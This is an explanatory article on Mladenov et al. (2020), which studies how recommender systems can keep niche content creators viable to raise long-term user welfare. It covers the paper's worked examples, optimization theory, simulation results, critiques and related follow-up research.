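# Mladenov et al. (2020): recommending content for long-term user welfare by keeping creators viable

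## The problem the paper addresses, shown with six users and three creators

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, songs, posts or products an online platform shows to each person. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (2020), a machine-learning paper by Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, is about a side effect of the usual way of choosing. If a platform always shows people whatever suits them best at that moment, some of those who make the content may get too small an audience to carry on, and the users who liked their work best end up worse off. The paper develops a way for a platform to keep such creators when doing so benefits users as a group. A creator here is anyone who supplies content to a platform; the paper's term is "provider".

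Martin Mladenov, Kevin Swersky and Craig Boutilier of Google Research wrote the paper with Elliot Creager and Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and Omer Ben-Porat of the Technion in Israel. Creager did the work as a student researcher at Google, and Ben-Porat did part of his as an intern there. The paper appeared at the 37th International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, which met online in July 2020. It presents a mathematical model, some results about the model, and simulations of a method called LP-RS, which solves a linear program to match users with creators and then rounds the answer. It reports no trial on a live platform.

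### How a recommender picks

Most large recommenders begin by representing the user's query (a typed search, or a request for something to watch) and each creator or item as a vector, or list of numbers. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a tutorial by De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), gives the example of describing a film by two numbers, its position on a scale from comedy to drama and its position on another from horror to romance. Real systems learn their scales from past behaviour, so the scales need not have names, and the classic versions use between 20 and 100 of them.

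The score for a match is the dot product of the query and creator vectors. To compute it, you multiply the numbers in the same position and add the results. A query of (3, 1) and a creator at (2, 0) give 3×2 + 1×0 = 6. A creator at (1, 2) gives 5, so the first creator is the better match. Mladenov and colleagues write the score as r(q, c) = q·c and call it the user's immediate reward.

The industry still works roughly this way. De Pasquale and colleagues describe today's standard as the "two-tower" design, in which one neural network produces the user vectors and another produces the item vectors. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes the same design as a common way to find candidates, which a separate step then ranks, and contrasts it with newer systems that generate the next item directly.

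The ranking step mostly scores engagement, meaning measured user activity such as views, clicks or watch time. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), the score on most platforms is mainly a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will click, comment, share and so on. The social network X published its code in January 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), which reviewed the code, a model predicts 15 kinds of reaction to each post, from likes to blocks, and the software combines the predictions into one number, sorts the posts and shows the top ones. One step lowers the score of an author who appears repeatedly in the same feed, but X includes it to give that reader variety.

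A myopic policy always gives a user the best-matching creator now, ignoring later effects. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) presents a good case for this rule. Suppose a platform knows exactly how much every user would enjoy every creator, and tastes and content never change. Giving each user the top match then maximizes the total enjoyment of all users. It is also easy to compute, because the platform can serve each user without considering the others. According to the 2023 paper, most practical recommenders of any importance work this way.

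The argument needs the set of creators to stay the same whatever the platform recommends. Mladenov and colleagues drop that condition.

### Six users on a line

The paper's first example places three creators and six users on a line that represents a range of topics. Creator 1 is at 0, creator 2 at 2 and creator 3 at 4. Users 1 and 2 want exactly what creator 1 makes, so they are also at 0. User 4 is at the same point as creator 2, and user 6 at the same point as creator 3. Users 3 and 5 are each nearly undecided between two creators. User 3 is 1−ε from creator 1 and 1+ε from creator 2, where ε is a small positive number, and user 5 is placed the same way between creators 2 and 3.

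A user's reward is 2 minus the distance to the creator she gets. This example uses distance instead of the dot product because distance is easier to draw. Google's *Candidate generation overview* lists both as common measures of similarity. The two rank items identically when all the vectors have the same length.

Time is divided into epochs, fixed periods after which the platform adds up users' utility and creators decide whether to stay. In the example, each user makes one query per epoch, and her utility is her reward. User welfare is the sum of all users' utilities (the paper's term is "social welfare", though it excludes creators' utility). Each creator has a viability threshold, ν, the engagement the creator needs in an epoch to stay on the platform. Here ν is two users for every creator.

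| User | Position | Myopic policy, first epoch | Myopic policy, every later epoch | Users 3 and 5 moved, every epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1−ε | 1+ε | 1+ε | 1−ε |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3−ε | 1+ε | 1+ε | 1−ε |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| User welfare | | 10+2ε | 8+2ε | 10−2ε |

Under the myopic policy, creator 1 gets users 1, 2 and 3, creator 2 gets users 4 and 5, and creator 3 gets only user 6. Welfare in that first epoch is 10+2ε, the most that any matching can give. But creator 3 falls short of the threshold and leaves. The nearest remaining creator to user 6 is creator 2, at a distance of 2, which gives her a reward of 0. Welfare drops to 8+2ε and stays there. Creators 1 and 2 now have three users each, enough to stay, so they form an equilibrium, which is a set of creators that stays viable in every later epoch under a given policy.

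To keep creator 3, the platform has to send someone there along with user 6. User 5 is the natural choice, since the move lowers her utility by only 2ε. But if she is the only one moved, creator 2 has just user 4 and leaves. User 4 is then 2 away from either neighbouring creator, and welfare settles at 8, slightly lower than under the myopic policy. So the platform also has to move user 3 from creator 1 to creator 2. Each creator then has two users and stays, and welfare is 10−2ε in every epoch.

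Mladenov et al. (2020) call this subsidizing a creator. The platform sends a user to a slightly worse match so that a creator reaches the threshold, and no money is involved. Users 3 and 5 each lose 2ε in every epoch, indefinitely, and nothing in the model compensates them. User 6 benefits, getting a reward of 2 instead of 0. Creator 1 also loses one of three users, but user welfare does not include that loss.

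Compared with the myopic policy, the subsidy lowers welfare by 4ε in the first epoch and raises it by 2−4ε in each later epoch. With ε at 0.1, the myopic policy yields 10.2 in the first epoch and 8.2 in each later one, while the subsidy yields 9.8 in every epoch. After two epochs, the total is 18.4 under the myopic policy and 19.6 with the subsidy. The second epoch more than makes up for the first as long as ε is below one quarter. If ε were above one half, the subsidy would lower welfare in every epoch, but then users 3 and 5 would hardly count as undecided.

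Mladenov and colleagues call the matching optimal for any horizon of at least two periods. However, a platform that knew which epoch was the last could gain an extra 4ε by returning to the myopic policy for that epoch. This gain does not change the average over an endless run, which is the quantity they maximize.

### Who bears the cost

Mladenov et al. also consider how badly a policy treats the user it treats worst. A user's regret is the utility she would get from a policy tailored to her minus the utility she actually gets, and maximum regret is the largest regret of any user. For the subsidized matching, maximum regret is 2ε, which users 3 and 5 each lose. For the myopic policy in the long run, it is 2, because a policy tailored to user 6 would have kept creator 3. In this example, the matching with the higher welfare also has the lower maximum regret.

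Mladenov et al. compare this policy with another way of keeping creator 3, which is to send user 3 to creator 3 and everyone else to their best match. All three creators stay, and user 5 keeps her full 1+ε. Mladenov et al. give user 3 a reward of 0 and a regret of 1+ε, for a total welfare of 9+ε. These figures don't follow from the stated formula. User 3 is 3+ε away from creator 3, so her reward should be 2 minus that distance, or −1−ε, which lowers total welfare to 8. Getting 9+ε requires the unstated assumption that rewards can't fall below zero. The lesson holds either way, since for small ε both 8 and 9+ε are well short of 10−2ε. But without the floor at zero, this alternative would be worse for users than letting creator 3 leave, since the myopic policy gives a welfare of 8+2ε.

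A second example in the paper shows that raising welfare can also raise maximum regret. There are two creators and twelve users. Creator 1 needs two users to stay, and creator 2 needs ten. Nine users prefer creator 2 but are so far from it that each gets a reward of only ε. Users 1 and 2 are located at creator 1, and user 3 is between the two creators, with a reward of 1+4ε from creator 1 or 1−4ε from creator 2. Under the myopic policy, creator 2 gets only nine users and leaves, and welfare is 5+4ε (again with rewards floored at zero). A policy that strictly maximizes user welfare would send user 3 to creator 2, which keeps creator 2 viable and raises welfare to 5+5ε. User 3 loses 8ε so that nine others can each gain ε, and maximum regret rises from ε to 8ε.

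The six-user example is designed so that two users are almost indifferent, so the subsidy takes little from them. De Pasquale and colleagues, who cite the paper, offer a less convenient example. Two groups of 100 users both like creator 1 best (0.9 on a scale of relevance), while a group of ten likes creator 2 best (also 0.9) and gets only 0.2 from creator 1. Creators are likely to leave when their share of all recommendations is below about 10%. Top-match recommendation gives creator 2 ten users out of 210, or under 5%, so she probably leaves. With a sharp cut-off at 10%, she would need eleven more users. Those who would lose least by moving are in the second large group, who rate her at 0.4. Moving eleven of them loses 5.5 in relevance per round and saves the small group 7. The gain still exceeds the loss, but by a much thinner margin than in the six-user example.

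The example also includes creator 3, whom hardly anybody wants. A rule that guarantees every creator a minimum share of recommendations would force the platform to promote her too. Mladenov and colleagues avoid this by counting only user welfare. The platform subsidizes a creator when doing so makes users as a group better off, and otherwise lets her leave. Choosing which creators to keep is easy with three but is a hard optimization problem with thousands.

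### What the argument assumes

Everything above rests on two assumptions about how people and platforms behave.

One assumption is that creators leave when their engagement falls below a threshold. Mladenov et al. say that the threshold reflects a creator's incentives to take part, "social, economic, or otherwise", and they allow for some randomness in the decision to leave. Once a creator has left, the platform can no longer recommend her to anyone. Without this assumption, the myopic policy would be the right one. It also matters that the example measures engagement by the number of visits, regardless of how much users enjoy them. User 5 therefore counts as much as user 6 towards keeping creator 3 on the platform, although she gets only about half as much out of creator 3.

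Mladenov and colleagues accept that recommenders generally aim at engagement. Their other assumption is that a platform best serves its long-run engagement by maximizing user utility, since users who get what is valuable to them stay satisfied with the platform. This lets them put user welfare in the objective where a company would put engagement, and it gives a profit-seeking platform its own reason to adopt their matching.

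As a further simplification, the platform knows every user's interests and every creator's position and threshold, and none of these change. Mladenov et al. call this complete knowledge unrealistic and expect incomplete information to make the problem worse. Boutilier and colleagues retold the example in 2023 with eight users and two creators, and noted that it also leaves out creators who act strategically and rival platforms that anyone could move to.

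## Theory: the matching problem and what has been proved about it

Mladenov and colleagues set up a mixed-integer linear program to find the best set of creators to keep. In such a program, the objective and constraints are weighted sums, and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

The unknowns are π(q, c), the share of queries of type q that the platform sends to creator c, and y(c), which is 1 if the platform keeps creator c and 0 if it lets her go. The platform knows Q(q), the number of queries of type q it expects in an epoch, as well as every reward r(q, c) and every threshold ν(c).

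| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| Maximize Σ Q(q) π(q, c) r(q, c) over all q and c | Make the total expected reward as large as possible |
| Σ π(q, c) = 1 over all c, for each q | Match every query |
| π(q, c) ≤ y(c) for each q and c | Use only creators marked as staying |
| Σ Q(q) π(q, c) ≥ ν(c) y(c) over all q, for each c | Give each creator marked as staying at least her threshold |
| y(c) is 0 or 1 | A creator stays or goes |

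Multiplying the threshold by y(c) makes the constraint conditional. A creator with y(c) = 1 must get at least ν(c), while a creator with y(c) = 0 gets nothing and has no minimum to meet. The objective contains no bonus for keeping creators.

The full version also weights each reward by when it comes in the epoch, which is a simple way to model diminishing returns. If the weights halve each time, a user's third match counts a quarter as much as her first. Subsidizing a struggling creator then reduces user welfare less, because the platform can send the creator a user's third query, which still counts as a full visit.

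### Why one epoch is enough

The program covers a single epoch. Mladenov and colleagues argue that repeating its solution every epoch maximizes average welfare over an infinite run. All the creators the solution uses reach their thresholds, so they remain in the next epoch and the same matching works again.

A policy that changes over time could do better than the program's solution for a while, for instance by using popular creators who are going to leave anyway. But there are finitely many creators, and those who leave don't come back, so departures must eventually stop. From then on, every creator in use reaches her threshold, which means each epoch's matching satisfies the program's constraints and can't do better than its solution. The early gains last for only finitely many epochs, so they don't change the average over an infinite number of epochs.

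Besides complete knowledge, this argument depends on the mix of queries staying the same from epoch to epoch and on the traffic in each epoch exactly equalling its expected value. Mladenov and colleagues justify the traffic assumption by the law of large numbers, since random variation mostly averages out over a huge number of users.

That justification is weakest for niche creators, who have the least traffic to average over. In an example from Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023), *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, two types of user are equally common, and each type has its own favourite creator. In each period 100 users arrive, and each creator needs 40 of them. Each creator gets 50 on average, but in about 3.5% of periods one of them gets fewer than 40, and within 200 periods one of them will almost certainly have left for good. Mladenov and colleagues suggest raising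 the thresholds in the program to leave a safety margin, which makes such departures rarer but requires larger subsidies.

### How hard the problem is

Mladenov and colleagues state that the program is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They argue that setting every threshold to zero gives the facility location problem, which is to choose where to open, say, warehouses so as to serve customers well. That problem is hard because each warehouse costs money to open, but the program has no corresponding penalty for keeping a creator. With thresholds of zero, the platform can keep every creator and give each query its best match, so this special case is trivial.

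The conclusion is still correct. A short proof, not the paper's, starts from exact cover by 3-sets, a standard NP-complete problem. Given a set of elements and a list of triples of those elements, the task is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once. Each element becomes a user with one query, and each triple becomes a creator. A user gets a reward of 1 from any creator whose triple contains her element and 0 from the rest. Every creator has a threshold of 3.

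If there is an exact cover, the platform can keep only the creators in it, and every user gets 1. Conversely, if some matching gives every user 1, each creator who stays can receive queries only from the three users in her triple, and she needs all three queries in full. So no two of these creators share a user, and together they serve everyone, which means their triples form an exact cover. A fast algorithm for the program would therefore also solve exact cover quickly.

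Ben-Porat and Torkan also reduce from exact cover in their published proof for a closely related problem. They conclude that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of creators in some cases, but this reduction proves only that the problem is NP-hard.

### What an approximation can guarantee

Once the platform has decided which creators to keep, the rest is easy, because fixing every y(c) leaves an ordinary linear program. The difficulty lies in choosing the set. Let g(C) be the highest welfare possible when exactly the creators in C stay. Mladenov and colleagues prove that g is submodular, meaning that an extra creator adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one:

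g(C ∪ {a, b}) − g(C ∪ {b}) ≤ g(C ∪ {a}) − g(C)

In the six-user example, adding creator 3 raises welfare by 2−2ε if only creator 2 is there, but by 2−4ε if creator 1 is there too, because creator 2 then needs a subsidy as well.

The proof tracks which users move when a creator joins. In its diagram, each creator is a point, and each user who moves from one creator to another is an arrow. If the matchings before and after are both optimal, the arrows form chains that end at the new creator. She takes a user from one creator, who may take a replacement from another, and so on. Mladenov and colleagues splice together chains from two such diagrams to show that a creator who joins the smaller set of creators can gain at least as much for users as she would by joining the larger one.

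Mladenov et al. (2020) conclude that adding creators greedily, one at a time, achieves at least 1/e (about 37%) of the best possible welfare. Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, found a gap in this step. The guarantee for the simple greedy method requires that g never fall as creators are added, but it can, because keeping a creator whom hardly anybody wants takes users away from better matches. Huttenlocher and colleagues repair the proof with a more complicated greedy algorithm, which lowers the guarantee to just under 1/e. They also prove that a set of creators can stay if and only if their thresholds add up to no more than the total number of queries. The algorithm relies on this fact, which the 2020 paper doesn't prove.

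The guarantee also requires non-negative rewards. If the best possible welfare is −10, 37% of it is −3.7, which is higher than any matching can achieve. Huttenlocher and colleagues build this condition into their model, but Mladenov and colleagues don't state it, and in one of their simulated settings no reward is above zero. Adding a constant to every reward removes the negative values without changing which matching is best, but the guarantee then applies to the larger total and implies little about the original one.

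Both proofs cover creators who count visits. Mladenov and colleagues only sketch an argument for creators who instead count something like watch time, where some users contribute more than others. They refer readers to an extended version for the full proof, but the identifier they list for it is that of the paper itself.

Even where the 37% guarantee holds, it is weak. With ε at 0.1, the myopic policy achieves 84% of the best long-run welfare in the six-user example. The guarantee also doesn't cover LP-RS, the method the paper tests. LP-RS solves the linear program above, but lets each y(c) take any value between 0 and 1 until the final rounding. Mladenov and colleagues prefer LP-RS because it is faster, and they state no guarantee for it.

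The exact-cover construction illustrates what can go wrong. Suppose every element is in exactly three triples. Marking every creator as one-third staying and splitting each user's query evenly among her three creators satisfies all the relaxed constraints. It also reaches the maximum welfare, whether or not an exact cover exists. This solution therefore gives the rounding step no information about which creators to keep. Real data are unlikely to be this symmetrical, so how well LP-RS does in practice is an empirical question.

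### Non-linear utility and maximum regret

So far a user's utility has been a weighted sum of her rewards. Mladenov and colleagues also consider nonlinear utilities, such as an S-shaped curve on which the first decent match adds little, the next few add a lot and later ones add hardly anything. The value of one match then depends on the others, so the platform has to choose a user's matches as a bundle. With 100 creators and four queries, there are 100 million possible bundles per user.

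Column generation is a standard way to avoid listing every bundle. The algorithm first solves the linear program with only a few bundles. The solution yields dual values, such as what an extra visit to each creator is worth, and the algorithm uses them to find the missing bundle that would improve the result most. It adds that bundle and repeats until no other bundle helps. This still solves only a relaxed version of the problem, and Mladenov and colleagues give no guarantee for the result.

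Mladenov et al. also offer a way to limit how much any one user loses. The platform adds a variable MR, which must be at least as large as every user's regret, and subtracts λ·MR from the objective, choosing λ according to how much it cares about the largest regret. In the paper's twelve-user example, subsidizing creator 2 raises welfare by ε but raises maximum regret from ε to 8ε. The penalty grows by 7ελ, so the subsidy stops being worthwhile once λ exceeds 1/7, which is a fairly light penalty. Nine users then lose their favourite creator so that one user can keep hers. This can happen because maximum regret counts only the largest loss, regardless of how many users have smaller ones.

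### A floor for every creator

A platform could instead guarantee every creator a minimum audience, as in some proposals for fairness in recommendation. The example from De Pasquale and colleagues, with groups of 100, 100 and 10 users, allows a direct comparison. The totals below are new calculations from their relevance scores, and assume that a creator stays if she gets at least 21 of the 210 recommendations and leaves otherwise.

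| Policy | Users sent to creators 1, 2 and 3 | Welfare of the two large groups | Welfare of the small group | Long-run total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 210, 0, 0 | 180 | 2 | 182 |
| Conditional constraint | 189, 21, 0 | 174.5 | 9 | 183.5 |
| Floor for every creator | 168, 21, 21 | 155.6 | 9 | 164.6 |

The floor helps the small group exactly as much as the conditional constraint does, but it sends 21 users to creator 3, which reduces total welfare to well below that of the myopic policy.

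De Pasquale and colleagues propose a floor that avoids most of this waste by setting each creator's minimum in proportion to her total relevance to all users. That total is 59 for creator 2 and 1 for creator 3. A floor of 0.36 recommendations per unit of relevance gives creator 2 her 21 users and creator 3 about a third of a user. But a floor of 0.3 gives creator 2 fewer than 18 users, and she leaves, so the platform still has to know roughly where her threshold is.

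The advantage of the conditional constraint in this example is only 1.5, and it depends on the sharp cut-off. De Pasquale and colleagues use a smooth curve, on which a creator with exactly 10% of recommendations has an even chance of staying. Moving another user to creator 2 reduces the advantage by 0.5, so moving three more eliminates it. With 24 users, creator 2 would still have about a one in five chance of leaving. If she faces that risk in every round, the platform has no long-run reason to keep her unless it cares about the small group in particular, and not only about total user welfare.

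### When users can leave too

Huttenlocher and colleagues let users leave the platform, whereas in the 2020 model they stay however poor their matches become. The platform matches each user with a fixed number of creators at a time, and she quits for good if any of them is too far from her interests or if the platform can't fill her list. Creators still quit when their audience is too small.

Departures can then spread. In one of the paper's examples, creators and users alternate along a line, each user receives two creators, and each creator needs two users. Under the myopic policy, the creator at one end gets only one user and leaves. That user no longer has two creators she likes, so she leaves too, and the next creator is then one user short. Departures continue until only two users and two creators remain, however long the line was. A different matching would have kept everyone. In another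 example, the myopic policy loses every user, so its long-run engagement is zero.

A total collapse can happen even if no users leave. If two creators each need four users and the myopic policy gives them three each, both creators leave at the same time, even though the six users would have been enough to keep one of them.

These results describe worst cases. Huttenlocher and colleagues find that the myopic policy also does badly on average when they place users and creators at random. However, the settings they analyze are unusual. In one, every user receives more than half of the creators on the platform, and in the other, the number of creators grows without limit while the number of users stays fixed.

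Letting users leave also makes the optimization much harder. Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that finding a solution within any constant factor of the best is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can have a guarantee like 1/e unless P = NP. They start from the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked. Each point becomes a creator, and each link becomes a user who accepts only the two creators it connects. Each creator needs all of her users, so two linked creators can't both stay. For practical use, they propose serving creators with the smallest potential audiences first. They also give a clustering method with a guarantee, provided that every user has enough similar users and creators around her.

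### When the platform has to learn, and creators adapt

Ben-Porat and Torkan drop the assumption that the platform knows what users like. The platform still knows each creator's threshold, but it has to learn from feedback how much each type of user enjoys each creator and how common each type is. The danger is that a creator leaves before the platform discovers her value.

Always keeping every creator, or never subsidizing any, can lose a fixed share of welfare forever. Suppose two types of user each enjoy only their own creator, and the creators need 10 and 60 of every 100 visits to stay. If the types are equally common, subsidizing the second creator with visits from the other type satisfies about 90 users in 100, while letting her leave satisfies 50. If only a tenth of users want her, subsidizing her satisfies 50 and letting her leave satisfies about 90.

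Their algorithm keeps every creator above her threshold while it gathers data, then commits to a set of creators. Over T recommendations, its total shortfall against a fully informed platform grows roughly as T^(2/3), provided that periods are neither too short nor too long and there is enough traffic to keep every creator during the trial phase. For a million recommendations, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1%. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If the thresholds are also unknown, every algorithm can lose a fixed share of welfare, because a platform can locate a threshold only by going below it, which causes the creator to leave.

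Creators in all of these models either carry on as before or quit. *Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023) lets them change what they make. A creator sees only how her own audience reacts, while the platform can estimate demand for content that nobody has made yet. The platform can therefore suggest a topic to her and promise a minimum audience if she tries it. Under certain conditions, a series of such prompts leads creators to the mix of content that is best for users, where they have no reason to change again. In principle, this could replace a permanent subsidy with a temporary one. The model assumes that creators follow their own best guess about what will do well and don't try to manipulate the platform.

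Creators can also respond by working more or less hard. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that earns money from advertising. The quality of a creator's work is her ability times her effort, and she puts in effort because she values attention. When the platform shows her work to one more viewer, that viewer gains or loses directly, and the creator works harder, which improves the content for everyone else who watches it. The platform's best policy takes both effects into account, so it sometimes shows people content that isn't worth their time. This is much like the subsidy in the 2020 paper, but its purpose is to raise quality rather than to keep creators from leaving.

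In Chen and colleagues' model, the best policy gives no attention to creators below a certain ability and a substantial amount to those just above it. This resembles a viability threshold, though the model doesn't assume one. In niche categories, only very able creators are worth including.

Their results also bear on the assumption that a platform serves its own long-run interest by maximizing user utility. If the platform knows how much viewers value quality and how able creators are, the most profitable allocation of content is the one that creates the most value for viewers. But the platform then adds advertisements until viewers are no better off than if they had stayed away. Without that knowledge, the platform cannot capture all of the value, and the most profitable allocation differs from the one that is best for viewers. Niche creators must also meet a higher standard, and whole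 categories can disappear.

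## Simulation: what the experiments did and found

LP-RS has no guarantee, so the case for using it depends on the simulations in the 2020 paper. Mladenov and colleagues used RecSim, an open-source Google toolkit for building artificial recommender environments, to compare LP-RS with the myopic policy. A researcher writes rules for how simulated users and content behave, and the software runs them. In *RecSim*, Mladenov and Hsu (2019) recommend the toolkit for testing ideas before risking a live experiment, but they say they do not aim to reproduce all user behavior faithfully.

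### The simulated platform

In each epoch, the software draws one random query for each user from that user's fixed range of interests, and the policy matches it to one or more creators. Creators who fall short of the viability threshold then leave permanently. All creators have the same threshold, and their content never changes.

For the simplest tests, Mladenov and colleagues generated synthetic data. They scattered 50 creators across a space of topics and placed users in clusters around them. In the uniform version, no topic is systematically more popular than another. In the skewed version, topics near the centre attract many users, while topics at the edges attract a few loyal users whose queries vary less. A user's reward is the negative of her distance from the creator, so the highest possible reward is 0.

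Two other tests take people's tastes from real data. MovieLens is a public collection of film ratings, and the version used here has about 100,000 ratings of 9,000 films by 600 people. The Twitter data record who followed whom in 2010. Mladenov and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 accounts and treated the 500 with the most followers as creators. The users were the accounts that followed at least one of these creators. For both datasets, they trained vectors and used the dot product as the reward.

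| Test | Creators | Users | Recommendations per user | Threshold (visits per epoch) | Most creators who could stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, uniform and skewed | 50 | 4,412 to 4,672 | 1 | 80 | 50 |
| Synthetic, regret | 50 | about 900 | 4 | 9 | 50 |
| Synthetic, large | 50 | about 10,000 | 1 | 78.5 | 50 |
| MovieLens | 250 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Twitter | 300 | 566 | 1 | 10 | 56 |

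The last column is a new calculation that divides the visits in an epoch by the threshold. On MovieLens, no policy could keep more than 100 of the 250 creators, and on Twitter none could keep more than 56 of the 300. Each creator needs ten visits, but an equal split would give each one four on MovieLens and fewer than two on Twitter. Most creators will therefore leave under any policy, and a policy that ignores thresholds wastes many visits on them. These settings put the myopic policy at a disadvantage, and Mladenov and colleagues don't say whether the settings resemble any real platform.

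The first synthetic test has just enough traffic to keep every creator viable. The viability threshold is between 86% and 91% of an equal share, so under the myopic policy a creator only slightly less popular than average risks falling below it.

(The 1,000 MovieLens users are more than the 600 people in the data. Presumably the simulation uses some of them more than once.)

### Welfare and surviving creators

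Mladenov and colleagues ran the first synthetic test five times for each policy, with ten epochs per run. The table gives averages, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Tastes | Policy | Average welfare (maximum 0) | Surviving creators, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Myopic | −2.41 ± 0.59 | 43.8 ± 1.9 |
| Uniform | LP-RS | −1.23 ± 0.57 | 48.0 ± 2.1 |
| Skewed | Myopic | −5.68 ± 0.61 | 34.4 ± 2.0 |
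| Skewed | LP-RS | −3.40 ± 1.10 | 42.0 ± 3.4 |

The reward is minus a distance, so the skewed result means that LP-RS brought the average user about 40% closer to the creator recommended to her. With uniform tastes, the distance was smaller to begin with, and LP-RS cut it by about half. Both differences in reward are about twice the larger standard deviation, which is reasonably clear for five runs.

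With uniform tastes, there was little room for improvement. The paper's appendix gives the topic space ten dimensions (the main text has two) and the users a variance of 0.1. If that variance applies to each dimension, a typical query is about 1 unit from the centre of its cluster even when every creator stays, so −1.23 is close to the maximum.

The skewed case is harder to judge. LP-RS lost eight creators although the traffic could have supported all 50. Losing them may have been best for users, since keeping everyone would have meant moving many people to poor matches. But the rounding step may also have produced a poor matching, or random variation in traffic may have pushed some creators below the threshold. Comparing LP-RS with the linear program's solution before rounding would be one check, because no matching can have higher expected welfare than that solution. Mladenov and colleagues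 don't report this comparison. They also give no figures for the greedy method. They call its welfare indistinguishable from that of LP-RS in one place, but say in another that LP-RS performs better.

The results of the larger tests appear in graphs, without a table of numbers. LP-RS soon settled on a larger set of creators than the myopic policy did, and average utility was higher. But in the synthetic data, some of the users whom the myopic policy served best were worse off under LP-RS, as one would expect if they were supplying the subsidies.

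### What "utility" measures in the real data

In the MovieLens test, each "creator" is a single film. A film has no costs to cover and can't be discouraged by a small audience, so the test uses MovieLens data for people's tastes but not for how creators behave.

To estimate people's tastes in films, Mladenov and colleagues discarded the ratings and kept only whether a person had rated each film. They acknowledge that the resulting score measures how likely someone is to watch a film, not how highly they would rate it, so a film that everybody watched and nobody liked would score well. For Twitter, the score predicts whether one account follows another.

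In both tests with real data, higher "user welfare" means more predicted engagement. Because the tests use one measure for both, they can't test the paper's assumption that a platform best serves its long-run engagement by maximizing user utility. They also can't show that keeping more creators makes people better off in any sense beyond watching and following.

The data also contain no long-run effects, so everything that happens over time in the 2020 simulations comes from rules the researchers wrote. Mladenov and Hsu had warned in 2019 that it is hard to predict from static datasets, including a version of MovieLens, how a very different policy would perform over time.

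### Maximum regret

Another synthetic test, with skewed tastes, measures how poorly LP-RS serves the user it serves worst. Each user gets four recommendations per epoch, and each one counts γ times as much as the one before. Returns diminish steeply at γ = 0.1, where the second recommendation is worth a tenth of the first, while at γ = 1 all four count equally. Mladenov and colleagues tried twelve values of γ, and this table shows five of them.

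| γ | Welfare: myopic | Welfare: LP-RS | Gain | Maximum regret: myopic | Maximum regret: LP-RS | Surviving creators: LP-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.49 | 18.02 | 34% | 10.17 | 7.24 | 47.2 |
| 0.51 | 23.08 | 30.44 | 32% | 17.40 | 14.19 | 44.8 |
| 0.75 | 33.44 | 43.69 | 31% | 25.21 | 24.61 | 41.8 |
| 0.84 | 37.91 | 49.51 | 31% | 28.57 | 28.95 | 39.8 |
| 1 | 48.59 | 63.62 | 31% | 36.62 | 37.89 | 34.2 |

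Compared with the myopic policy, LP-RS raised welfare by 31% to 34% at every value of γ. When returns diminished steeply, it also lowered maximum regret by more than a quarter, because users lose little when their later matches are used as subsidies. This reduction shrank as γ rose and later matches counted for more, and it disappeared somewhere between γ = 0.75 and γ = 0.84. At γ = 1, maximum regret was slightly higher under LP-RS, but the difference (1.27) was smaller than the standard deviation of the LP-RS figure (1.39).

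The comparisons at the twelve values of γ are not independent, because the myopic policy does not depend on γ. It kept 11.8 creators every time, and its welfare divided by the total weight of the four matches (1 + γ + γ² + γ³) is always about 12.1, so its twelve results are in effect one result rescaled.

The percentages also need some caution. Every welfare figure here is positive, yet the reward the paper states for synthetic data can never exceed zero. Mladenov and colleagues must have used a different reward or added a constant, and they don't explain which. If they added a constant, a larger one would make the same improvement a smaller percentage. Regret is a difference between two utilities, so a constant wouldn't affect it.

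Another puzzle is that the myopic policy kept so few creators, even though an epoch had about eight times as many visits as all 50 needed together. A dot-product reward could explain both puzzles, because scores could then be positive and a few creators with large values in their vectors could score highest for many users.

### Two methods that did worse

Mladenov and colleagues tested a simpler policy that picks creators at random, with better matches more likely, and it did worse than the myopic policy. In their model, a visit does nothing to retain a creator who still ends up below the threshold, so a subsidy has to send particular creators enough visits to reach it. Random sampling makes many users' matches worse without doing this.

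It is not entirely clear what Mladenov et al. tested. They call the policy a Boltzmann distribution, which would use exponentials of the scores, but the formula they print divides each score by the sum of all scores. Because the rewards in the synthetic data are negative, that formula would make the worst matches the most likely, and a poor result would be unsurprising.

Column generation, the method for nonlinear utilities, was unreliable. Mladenov and colleagues tested it on smaller problems because it is slower. It kept more creators than the myopic policy in the early epochs, but in some settings its matching changed from one epoch to the next and the number of creators slowly declined. They suspect the cause was rounding errors or stopping the algorithm too early, after 300 iterations. The part of the paper on more realistic utilities therefore has little experimental support.

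### What LP-RS knows in advance

In all these tests, LP-RS is given the simulator's true thresholds, creator positions and query distribution. Creators also leave according to the rule that the linear program assumes. The results therefore show how much planning helps when the model is right and the platform has perfect information. This is informative because the myopic policy could have done almost as well. But the results don't show how much of the gain would remain if the platform had to estimate the thresholds.

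The theory assumes that each creator gets exactly the expected traffic. The simulations relax this assumption by making queries random, and LP-RS still did well. However, most of the tests lasted only ten epochs. In Ben-Porat and Torkan's example, chance dips in traffic almost certainly drive out a creator in the long run, but the risk within ten periods is only about 30%. A platform could correct for such shortfalls as they arise. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple rule that raises the scores of content that is behind schedule for its target audience, in proportion to how far behind it is.

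### An agent that learns and counts creators' satisfaction

Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues, including Mladenov and Boutilier, built a richer environment on top of RecSim in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (2021). In this environment, users' tastes drift towards what they have enjoyed. Creators make more content when the response is good, move towards topics that are well received, and leave if their own satisfaction drops below a threshold.

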